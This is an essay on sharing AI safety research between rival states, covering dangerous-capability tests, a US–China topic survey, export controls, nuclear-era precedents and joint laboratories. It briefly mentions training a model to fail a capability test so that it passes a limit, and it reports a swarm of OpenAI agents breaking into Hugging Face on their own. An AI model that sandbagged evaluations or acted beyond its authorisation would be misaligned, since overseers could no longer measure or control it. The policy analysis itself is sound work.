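Now suppose the item is a set of 300 questions about making and spreading a pathogen, with an answer key and instructions for getting a model to perform at its best. The case for cooperating is much stronger here. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and they think a major AI-enabled attack may be possible within months or years.

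*Capabilities everywhere.* Developers tend to work to raise their scores on difficult tests, which is welcome for a test of arithmetic but not for this one.

*The rival's capabilities.* The recipient learns how the testers got the most out of the model. Such techniques can be as simple as telling a model to "think step by step", an example Bucknall and colleagues give. That instruction greatly improved performance on many tasks and is now a standing instruction in some models. The test would also give anyone trying to build a dangerous model a way to measure progress.

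*Other secrets.* The questions show which steps the testers think are hardest for a would-be attacker, and the answer key explains how to get past them. This is the worst of the four answers and would be decisive even if the other three were harmless.

The recipient could get round a capability limit by training its own model to fail these 300 questions. This sabotage might leave the rest of the model's knowledge of the subject intact.

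So the alliance should keep the test questions and answer key secret. It could still share the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, the method for checking that questions are sound, and perhaps overall scores. Each side could write its own secret test, and both could run a harmless one on ordinary laboratory biology to see whether their scoring agrees. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure computing environments that keep test data private. These might eventually let one side test the other's model without revealing the questions.

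The fourth step, checking the terms, matters here too. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a Chinese state-linked institute put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's order instead focused on how much a model would add to what an attacker could already do with the internet. A model that refuses every question could pass a content test and still be dangerous in the hands of anyone who could remove the refusals. Two governments could therefore both announce that their models had passed a biological safety test and mean different things. However, Siddiqui and colleagues see the two approaches converging.

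### Kimmel's survey of feasibility and value

An alliance also needs to know which topics are important enough to pursue and likely to produce results. In 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for US–China talks from 1 to 5, once for the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress and once for the topic's importance in reducing serious risks. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety in unofficial "Track II" dialogues, where researchers and former officials meet without formally representing their governments.

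Both groups thought that cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would work. Only two topics scored above 50% for feasibility among the former officials: nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already reached an agreement, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics came out ahead:

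- the risk that current or near-future models help someone use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists
- nuclear risk

With so few people, small differences between topics mean very little. Suppose individual ratings within a group typically differ from the group's average by about one point. Even if the seven officials had been a random sample, the margin of error on their average for a topic would be about 0.9 points, so a score of 3.2 could reflect a true average anywhere from 2.3 to 4.1. The two groups would have to differ by about 1.2 points on any one topic for the gap to be distinguishable from chance.

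The sample wasn't random, since Kimmel found the officials through professional contacts and the Track II participants through contacts and referrals. The officials had all worked for the American side, so their ratings are poor evidence of what Beijing would accept. The difference in optimism has at least two explanations. The former officials may know better how such talks fail, or people who choose to spend time on unofficial dialogues may be unusually hopeful about them.

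The survey still shows that a few people with long experience of these negotiations doubt that talks would achieve much, even on topics they consider important. A larger study, preferably one that includes Chinese officials, could start from its list of topics.

Kimmel's results seem to conflict with the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues, because biological weapons are near the top of Kimmel's list but tests for them do badly in the ratings. But Kimmel didn't ask about leakage, and the two governments could discuss biological risks without exchanging test questions. They could compare thresholds, or warn each other about a group trying to misuse a model. The most valuable topics may well contain the most dangerous items, which is another reason to sort items one by one.

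### Safety methods that improve products

Reviewers can apply all of this carefully and still misjudge where a line of research will lead. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people pick the better of two answers from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers the second scores highly.

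*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) presented an early version of training with human feedback as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. A reviewer worried about rivals would probably have approved the paper without much discussion. Five years later, *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI used much the same method for ChatGPT, released that November.

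A method from safety research made a model more useful to ordinary people than one more than a hundred times its size. A government can use the same method to train a model to avoid subjects it censors, because the model learns whatever its raters prefer.

This doesn't mean researchers should have kept the method secret. It made models more helpful and easier to steer, but didn't give them new knowledge of pathogens or software flaws. Nearly every good safety method will make a product somewhat better, so an alliance that refused to share anything with commercial value would have almost nothing left to share. It would do better to ask whether a method gives the recipient a sensitive capability. Making the recipient's models more useful in general is a drawback to weigh against the benefits of sharing, and it should count for more if the recipient is a rival short of compute.

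### Sensitive results that nobody expected

Research on a topic that looks safe sometimes produces a result that isn't. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with the help of one of the company's models. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new way to attack a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, and the company published both.

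On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This time they restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public.

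The July and December findings came from the same kind of research, and a committee sorting topics in June would have had no obvious reason to treat them differently. The December findings came from evaluations the companies run on unreleased models to learn what the models can do, and they show how an evaluation can expose other secrets. If a visiting Chinese or Emirati researcher had been working on those evaluations, restricting access afterwards would have been too late.

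The chance of such a surprise grows with the number of projects. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each joint project has a 2% chance per year of producing a result that one side would want to keep. With 20 independent projects, the chance of at least one such result in a year is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

An alliance that sorted its topics well could still expect a problem about every third year, so it needs to agree on a rule for handling surprises before it starts. For instance, each side could run risky tests on its own premises and hold new results for 30 days while a small group named in advance reviews them. The rule would have to apply equally to both sides, and each would suspect the other of abusing it. A delay can also reveal information, since a partner that normally hears about results every month will notice when they stop.

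The benefit of secrecy in such a case is uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently, and both point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, so a third laboratory may find the same weaknesses before long. But even a few months of secrecy would help, because organisations can use the time to switch to newer cryptography. The two companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027.

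### China's rules on what may leave

Anything the alliance is willing to exchange must also be legal for the other side to exchange. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, in a revision that also covers solar power and biotechnology. Across all three fields, the draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The ban would cover the core technology of models trained on the country's most sensitive data and of AI agents that serve national defence. Global Times, a state newspaper, quotes analysts who expect no harm to international exchange.

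*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, by the Chinese journalist 荣智慧 (2026), gives the most detailed account of the thresholds. The draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. It would also ban the export of technology for using AI to generate malicious code, and restrict technology for using AI to find software flaws.

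The last of these restrictions could hinder one of the two topics that Kimmel's former officials thought feasible. A joint project to fix flaws in open-source software has to find them first, and a Chinese laboratory might need a licence to share how its model finds them. Sharing the patch would probably be easier. A test of hacking ability could fall under the outright ban if it included examples of malicious code.

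Other research should be fairly easy to share. According to AsiaOne, the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, which would cover most protocols and much verification research. It also exempts access to models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so researchers in London could test a Chinese model over a network without Beijing's permission. They could need permission to run a restricted model on their own computers.

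The public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the proposal. At least two companies apparently registered quickly. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a 22 October announcement by an account affiliated with state media that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

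Publishing research is the simplest way to share it under both countries' rules, because American export controls generally don't apply to published research either. But an alliance can't attach conditions to a paper that anyone can download. If it shares with China only what it would be content to publish, it can't ask for anything in return. That is acceptable for an incident form or a method of checking compute, since the alliance benefits when China uses them. With a partner state such as the UAE, the alliance can privately share more research that it wouldn't publish, and it can attach conditions to that research.

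## Sharing safety methods with a rival state

Some safety methods are too sensitive to publish, and others work only if engineers from both sides meet. The United States has faced this problem with Moscow three times. It described the locks on its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, let Soviet scientists measure a nuclear test in Nevada in 1988, and from 1991 paid to guard and dismantle Soviet-built weapons.

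### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock inside a nuclear weapon. It blocks the arming circuit until someone enters a code, so a thief or mutinous officer without the code cannot set the weapon off. Early versions were little more than combination locks. Later ones required longer codes and disabled the weapon after a few wrong guesses.

The United States wanted the locks mainly because of its allies. It had placed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some on allied aircraft, and members of Congress who toured the bases in late 1960 found that a single American sentry might be the only guard keeping an ally from a bomb. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to buy locks for all the nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those with American units.

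The best-documented American disclosure of these locks to the Soviet Union is a public speech. John McNaughton, the general counsel of the Defense Department, described them at the University of Michigan in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. He presented them as a step the United States was taking alone that made both countries safer, and that the Soviet Union might want to take too. An academic journal printed the speech the next year. Some later accounts add private conversations between American and Soviet scientists, which may well have happened. Writers on AI policy often say that the United States gave the Soviet Union this technology, but the evidence that Washington handed over drawings or hardware is weak.

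So the Soviet Union learned that the locks existed and roughly what they did, but not how they fitted into a weapon's circuits. Those details are sensitive because a good lock sits so deep in the weapon that nobody can bypass it without wrecking the weapon, and explaining such a lock reveals a good deal about the weapon itself. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues more generally that a state can share a simple safety device by describing it, but that sharing a complicated one takes long contact between experts, who may reveal more than they intended.

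The Soviet Union did adopt locks and central control of the codes. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied both systems, judged the Soviet safeguards against unauthorised launch to be stricter in some ways than the American ones. But Soviet leaders had their own reasons to distrust officers with nuclear weapons, so nobody can say how much the speech contributed. In 1971 the two governments promised to keep improving their arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use, and to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war.

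The disclosure to Moscow caused very few problems, probably because it revealed so little. Later cases were harder. In the 1990s Washington declined to help China with PALs. After 2001 it spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal but did not share the locks, as David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007. American officials worried that sharing them might be illegal, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden "kill switch". A Chinese laboratory would have a similar worry about an American program that could shut down its models.

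### Measuring each other's bombs

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limits American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. By 1988 neither country had ratified it. Both said they were keeping to the limit, but the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations and wanted a better way to measure Soviet tests.

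The existing method was seismic. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, stations around the world record their size, and a formula converts the size into a yield:

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + *c*

Here *M* is the magnitude that the stations record, *q* is the yield in kilotons, *A* and *B* are constants from past tests, and *c* corrects for the rock under the test site. The hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the wave, while the rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, transmits it well, so a Soviet test looks bigger than an American one of the same yield. For an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, the formula for Nevada gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

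*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) attributes the accusations of cheating largely to this correction. An Air Force review panel accepted in 1977 that the United States needed to make a correction, but chose a value about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. With the best value, estimates for a few Soviet tests were still above 150 kilotons, but no more of them than random error would produce.

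Reagan preferred a hydrodynamic method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable, and a recorder times electrical pulses sent down the cable and back, which shows how fast the cable is getting shorter. A faster shock wave means a more powerful explosion. An error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimated yield by about 50 kilotons for explosions near the treaty limit.

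Methods for measuring a nuclear test's yield differ in what else they can reveal. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) compares hydrodynamic methods with radiochemistry, in which scientists analyse the explosion's debris. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test should fall between about 115 and 195 kilotons.

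| Method | What the measuring side needs | What else it could learn | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic, from abroad | Its own stations | Almost nothing about the weapon | 2 officially, 1.5–1.6 with the best techniques |
| Seismic, with a calibrated test site | Geological data and the yields of some past tests | Those yields and the geology | 1.3 |
| Hydrodynamic | A cable beside the bomb and staff on site for about ten weeks | How the other side prepares its tests, the shape of the container, and possibly the weapon's design from its electromagnetic pulse | 1.3 |
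| Radiochemical | Access to the site and perhaps details of the design | The weapon's design and performance | The benchmark for the others |

The Soviet Union suggested experiments at both countries' nuclear test sites in April 1987, and Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to them that December. Twenty experts from each country visited the other's site in January 1988. At the Moscow summit in May, ministers signed 105 pages of terms for the Joint Verification Experiment. Each country then exploded its own bomb while the other's scientists measured the explosion, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The two countries also exchanged yields and geological data for five of each country's earlier tests.

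Neither side gave away the design of its bomb. Lamb notes that the American recorders could not capture the sensitive part of the electromagnetic pulse, and that the United States could require the same of Soviet equipment. The Soviet Union at first proposed that each country supply the bomb for the other's site, so that the measuring side would know the true yield. The final agreement did not include this, so the scientists had no independent figure for the yield and agreed to treat the reading from a cable in the bomb's own hole as correct.

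The experiment helped both governments finish the treaty. They signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, the US Senate consented unanimously in September, and ratification followed on 11 December. The protocol let each side use the cable method or seismic stations inside the other's country to measure tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group, calls it the first agreement between the two countries to share data on their testing programmes.

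*Joint Verification Experiment*, an online archive of recollections, quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as saying that the experiment's main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. People tend to say generous things on such occasions, but the participants were the first scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories to work together, and some of them did so again after 1991.

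The measurements were embarrassing because, by Washington's favoured method, its own test appeared to have broken the treaty. American newspapers reported that the Nevada bomb had a planned yield of about 140 kilotons. The two American cables gave roughly 155 and 163, while the Soviet seismic estimate was 140. Lamb calculates that two readings so high had a chance of about one in 300 if the method was accurate to within 15% in Nevada, as the State Department said. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, they would have been unremarkable.

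A more serious complaint, made by van der Vink and Paine, is that the whole argument served to delay a complete ban on nuclear testing. The cable method needs a hole beside the bomb, so it can't find secret tests and could never have helped enforce a complete ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted a ban, but the best evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, who opposed one. Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post in Reagan's Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw the method's limits as a virtue, because time spent on it made demands for a ban easier to resist.

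Even the seismic method had been better than its critics claimed. With an uncertainty factor of 2, a 300-kiloton test had only one chance in 40 of appearing to be within the legal limit, and the chance that two such tests would both appear legal was one in 1,600. A government planning to cheat could not control whether the error made a test look smaller or larger. AI is harder to verify in this respect because a developer can train a model to do badly on a test.

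The Soviet Union carried out its last test on 24 October 1990, before the treaty entered into force, so the United States never used the protocol to measure a Soviet test. Two governments could similarly spend years agreeing on how to count the compute in a training run, and then find that compute is no longer a good predictor of what a model can do.

Export controls had also blocked a cheaper plan. In 1979 the United States proposed a seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then the Soviet army had entered Afghanistan, and new American technology controls prevented the instruments from being delivered. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and set up three stations around the Kazakh test site.

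### Paying to secure a rival's weapons

In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised fears that the Soviet government would lose control of its nuclear weapons. The country was breaking up, and about 30,000 of these weapons lay in what became four separate states. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help secure, transport and destroy them. Nikitin and Woolf (2014), in *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*, describe how this effort grew into programmes in several departments, which worked in many countries by 2014 and cost about $1.65 billion in 2013.

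The United States supplied money, equipment and training. Its contractors cut up missiles and submarines, and its engineers installed fences, cameras, tamper-evident seals and databases for tracking nuclear material. The two countries' weapons laboratories also arranged to work together directly. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, visited the Russian laboratory at Sarov in February 1992. The two laboratories began with experiments in basic physics, which exposed few secrets, and later worked on protecting plutonium and uranium.

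Both countries kept their warhead designs secret, and Russia withheld much more. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, repeatedly reported this problem. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* reports that Russian ministries often denied Americans access to important nuclear and biological sites, and that by early 2003 American systems helped protect 32% of Russia's weapons-usable material. GAO (2003) cites an estimated total of 600 tonnes, so about 400 tonnes lay outside those systems. An earlier audit, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, attributes much of the delay to Russian officials' fear of revealing national secrets. That fear was reasonable, because a list of weak points in a plant's security is useful to a spy as well as to the engineer fixing them.

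The programme still achieved a great deal. By May 2013 it had deactivated 7,616 warheads out of about 13,300 and destroyed 926 intercontinental missiles and 33 missile submarines, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022). Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all their nuclear weapons by the end of 1996. The programme had also found civilian work for more than 22,000 former weapons scientists. Under a separate deal, American power stations bought fuel that Russia had made from 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium taken out of warheads. At GAO's figure of 25 kg a bomb, that is enough for 20,000 weapons.

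The United States gained security, and Russia gained money and better protection against theft. Some members of Congress objected that the money Russia saved on dismantling old weapons could go towards new ones. Imported uranium raised the same problem in India, but it was easier to accept here because the Americans cut up missiles that could have hit the United States.

Russia did not always keep its commitments. For example, it failed to pay its $275 million share of a storage site at Mayak. As its economy recovered, it needed American money less. In October 2012 it refused to renew the main agreement, which expired the following June. A narrower agreement kept most of the nuclear security work going but ended joint work on dismantling missiles, bombers and chemical weapons. In December 2014, after its invasion of Ukraine and the American sanctions that followed, Russia ended nearly all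 the remaining joint work.

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) describes what this left behind at 25 Russian sites. Engineers had completed many, but not all, of the planned projects. At one site, they had not finished installing several kilometres of modern fencing, guard towers and sensors. Before signing the contract, Russia pulled out of a $1 million project to move guards at another site closer to the nuclear material. The Americans could also no longer observe the sites, so GAO found little information about their condition after 2014. Outside experts thought theft by insiders was the main danger.

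Whether the help lasted depended on its kind. A submarine cut up in 1998 stays dismantled, but a security camera installed that year is useful only if someone maintains it and watches the screen. Little help with AI would be as permanent as dismantling a submarine, because a rival that deletes a dangerous model may have kept a copy. Most of what an alliance could offer would need continuing support, as the camera does.

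The United States paid to make biological laboratories in Ukraine safer, and Russia has since used this help in propaganda as evidence of a secret weapons programme there. Russia took control of two of the laboratories in 2014.

A smaller exchange with China ended sooner. American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on guarding nuclear material in the mid-1990s and held a joint demonstration in Beijing in 1998. The next year a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchange stopped. The most serious of the alleged thefts dated from before the exchange began. Safety work with a rival can evidently end over something its participants had no part in.

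### How far AI meets the same conditions

Moscow could accept help in all three cases because it wanted the result for its own reasons. Soviet generals did not want warheads stolen, and by 1988 Gorbachev wanted arms agreements. Beijing probably also wants to prevent AI agents from escaping their operators' control and terrorists from using models to make pathogens. Its interest in protecting weights from theft is less clear. The closest AI equivalent of a PAL would be a way of storing weights so that no single employee could copy them, but this would not help with the many models whose weights Moonshot and Z.ai publish. American intelligence agencies might also prefer that security stay weak for Chinese models whose weights are private.

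The Soviet Union also already had the nuclear weapons that the safety measures protected. A lock for a bomb is useless to a state that has no bombs, which suggests testing AI methods by whether they would help a laboratory with poor models. A program that monitors an agent and halts it when it attacks another computer is of little use without a capable agent. A training method that makes an agent follow instructions more faithfully would help such a laboratory, because it also produces a better agent, as human feedback did for ChatGPT. The alliance could therefore share monitoring tools with China fairly freely while being more careful with training methods. It should still withhold the tools' logs, which would show what its own models had tried to do.

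In the nuclear cases, engineers could usually separate the protection from the weapon. They could build a fence around plutonium without knowing its shape. But much of an AI model's safety comes from training and ends up in the weights, mixed with everything else the model has learned. The parts that can be separated, such as monitoring, access controls and shutdown procedures, are mostly outside the model.

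Ownership is a bigger difference. Governments owned the bombs and employed or paid the people who guarded them, so a president could offer to show a rival how a lock worked. Private companies own the leading American models. Anthropic or OpenAI would have to agree to share a method, and their lawyers would want to know whether showing it to a Chinese engineer counts as an export.

Trust is less of an obstacle to sharing AI safety methods than it was to sharing nuclear locks. Pakistan could not easily have checked an American lock for a kill switch without help from its designers. A Chinese laboratory could read the code of an American monitoring program and then write its own version. That would be safer than running the American program, because hidden faults in code are hard to find, but McNaughton invited the Soviet Union to do roughly the same by copying the idea of the lock.

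A lock also gives more power to whoever holds the code. This was acceptable for nuclear weapons, since nearly everyone would rather have Brezhnev than a colonel in control of a Soviet warhead. It is more worrying for an AI model that reads citizens' messages, because a method that keeps the model obedient to its operator will also keep it obedient when the operator wants to find dissidents. In the break-even rule, this harm is part of *R*, the harm a recipient does with exactly what the alliance agreed to give it. The harm would be smallest for methods that only stop a system from acting, and larger for methods that make it follow orders better.

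### What the United States and China have tried

The United States and China first met formally to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy, and neither side offered a way to verify it. The statement is useful mainly as a public standard, as McNaughton's speech was.

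In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not set one up. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, probably with their government's knowledge. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue now existed and might meet again in about two months. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the United States also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work. By mid-October, according to AsiaOne, the governments had set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

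An incident in July shows why Washington and Beijing might want a channel for quick messages. A swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting on its own, broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing would have seen an attack from American computers and might have assumed that Washington had ordered it. Washington could quickly tell Beijing that the attack was an accident, which machines it came from and whether it had stopped, without explaining how the agents got in.

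Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok quote, thinks the proposal could become the first US–China mechanism for AI crises. Sun argues that the two sides need only accept that both are vulnerable, without first trusting each other. This is the usual case for limiting the talks to risk reduction. In a 2024 paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Graham Webster and Ryan Hass similarly advised the two governments to focus on military uses of AI and other subjects where progress was realistic. A narrow agenda also avoids asking China to accept being permanently behind. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up.

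Others want the talks to produce limits on what each country builds or releases. A notification system does nothing to prevent accidents, and it can give both governments the appearance of progress while their companies race. Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies supports the system but expects it to change little about the competition. The United States also has more to bargain with now, while China is short of chips, than it may have later. But limits require Beijing to believe that American companies will obey them too, and the United States would have to give it reason to believe this, probably by accepting checks on its own laboratories.

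The Soviet precedents don't show which approach is better. The 1971 promise to report nuclear accidents came out of the same negotiations that produced the first limits on strategic missiles eight months later, so a modest agreement on accidents doesn't have to replace limits. But in the verification dispute of the 1980s, officials used technical talks to delay limits. An alliance could reduce this risk if, when it agrees to the notification system, it also sets a date for discussing limits.

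### Why earlier channels failed

China has often not answered its direct lines to the United States. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan island, the American ambassador spent hours trying to get a call returned. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to the US defence secretary, even though their ministries had had a dedicated telephone link for about 15 years.

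The equipment worked each time. One common explanation is that Chinese officials will not speak in a crisis until their leaders have agreed on a position. Another is that Beijing sees answering as a favour to the side that caused the trouble. Either could apply to an AI incident, which may also develop faster than the crisis after a plane crash. If AI agents are spreading through a network, an answer the next morning could be too late.

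The 2015 agreement on hacking is a different kind of warning because it seemed to work for a while. Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets over computer networks for commercial gain, and they agreed on a hotline for cyber incidents. FireEye, an American security company, reported the next year that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise and at about the time the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was breaking the agreement.

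The promise may have reduced theft for two or three years, which would have been a real benefit, or Chinese hackers may have become fewer and more skilled for other reasons. Sceptics are right that it didn't last, but it required China to give up something profitable that was hard to detect. Reporting an accident is a much smaller sacrifice, especially if the other side is likely to notice the accident anyway. The notification system should therefore work best for incidents that have already crossed the border, and worst for a near miss inside a secret laboratory, where a report would reveal both the failure and the model's abilities.

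Using the channel when nothing is wrong would also help. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange routine messages such as notices of missile tests. Staff who send such messages every week know that the line works and who is on the other end, and they don't need a president's permission to reply. In 2023, when Russia suspended the last treaty limiting its strategic weapons, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches.

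An AI channel could carry similar messages, such as notices of planned cyber exercises, reports of newly discovered software flaws that affect both countries, and monthly tests. Companies would have to take part, since they are likely to know about an incident before their governments do. Harjani identifies their absence as a gap in the American proposal. Washington could also require American laboratories to notify it within an hour when their agents attack a foreign network. This rule would impose little burden, and Washington could adopt it without waiting for Beijing.

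## Admitting non-democratic states to a joint laboratory

A joint laboratory would involve much closer contact than a crisis channel, because scientists from all the member states would share its machines, data and buildings. Democracies have run several large scientific projects with dictatorships. These projects placed different limits on what members could take home, and some of those limits suit AI better than others.

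### CERN and its break with Russia

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with twelve member states, including communist Yugoslavia, which left in 1961 to save money. Spain joined that year under Franco, and Greece remained a member under its military junta. CERN did not need to require its members to be democracies because its founding convention restricted the work itself. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, points to a clause that rules out any "concern with work for military requirements". The same article of the convention obliges CERN to publish its results or make them generally available, so membership gave a dictatorship only slightly earlier access to them.

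The Soviet Union never joined CERN, but the two began cooperating formally in 1967, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). CERN supplied equipment for a new Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov, then the most powerful in the world, and in return CERN physicists could run experiments there. Russian institutes later built parts for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's 27-kilometre accelerator. Over a million brass shell casings from old Soviet Navy stocks went into one of the collider's detectors, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024). About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

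The CERN Council, which represents the member governments, suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks of the invasion of Ukraine and banned new projects with Russian institutions. Existing cooperation continued until 30 November 2024, 33 months after the invasion. In June 2022, the Council declared that it intended to end the cooperation agreement when it expired (CERN Council, 2022). Such agreements run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives six months' notice. The Council made its final decision in 2023 (CERN, 2023).

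CERN cut off Russian institutions but still admitted Russians employed elsewhere. Swissinfo reports that the decision affected over 400 researchers. About 90 could stay because they found posts with institutes in Europe or the United States. Physics Today reports that roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave, though they kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners also had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in funding for running costs and 50 million francs' worth of promised equipment.

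CERN kept its link with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow. The institute has its own agreement with CERN because it is formally an international organisation, with 16 member states. But critics of the link calculate that Russia supplies nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its staff. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that 13 of CERN's 23 members voted in June 2024 to end the agreement, three short of the two-thirds needed. Ukraine's delegate, Borys Grynyov, had warned that Dubna was a "backdoor" for Russian spies.

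The international institute at Dubna gives scientists only limited access to CERN. CERN starts no new projects with the institute and admits only Dubna scientists who were already taking part. Mikhail Kovalchuk, an ally of Putin who runs Russia's Kurchatov Institute, has also forbidden his staff to return to CERN through Dubna. Still, an AI laboratory that excluded a state but admitted international organisations would have to check who funds them and who employs their staff.

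Grynyov's warning is hard to assess. A spy gains little from results that CERN publishes anyway, but people who build detectors also learn a lot about electronics and computing. Kovalchuk called the Russians' return "a gift" because Russia was getting trained specialists back. They took home whatever they had learned in Geneva, and ending cooperation only made that happen sooner.

### ITER and parts built at home

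ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and they signed its founding treaty in 2006. The EU covers about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each, mostly by supplying parts instead of money. Each member orders its parts from factories at home and ships them to France. Russia shipped one of the reactor's large ring-shaped magnets from St Petersburg in November 2022, nine months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine began.

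Each member builds its parts at home, which limits what the others learn. They need to know a magnet's dimensions and performance, but not every detail of how the factory made it. The treaty does require members to license inventions made for the project to each other, free of charge for publicly funded fusion research, and to use the technology only for peaceful purposes. Trade secrets that a company had before the project get more protection. China therefore pays 9% of the cost and gets access to most of the project's inventions. The other members could accept this because commercial fusion power was decades away and the reactor isn't a weapon.

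The arrangement has been slow and expensive. In 2006 the members expected to spend about €5 billion and switch the reactor on in 2016. By 2024 the cost had passed €20 billion, and the start of research had slipped to 2034. Dividing the work among seven members was one of several causes. Sections of the reactor vessel from South Korea did not fit together closely enough to weld, and repairs took years. A frontier model that arrived even one year late would probably be worse than one that anybody could download by then.

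Russia remains in ITER despite EU sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported in September. The treaty lets members withdraw but has no procedure for expelling them, and the other members need the parts Russia supplies. At CERN, by contrast, Russia was only an observer, and its agreement had an end date. An alliance that might later want a state to leave should therefore avoid making it a full member.

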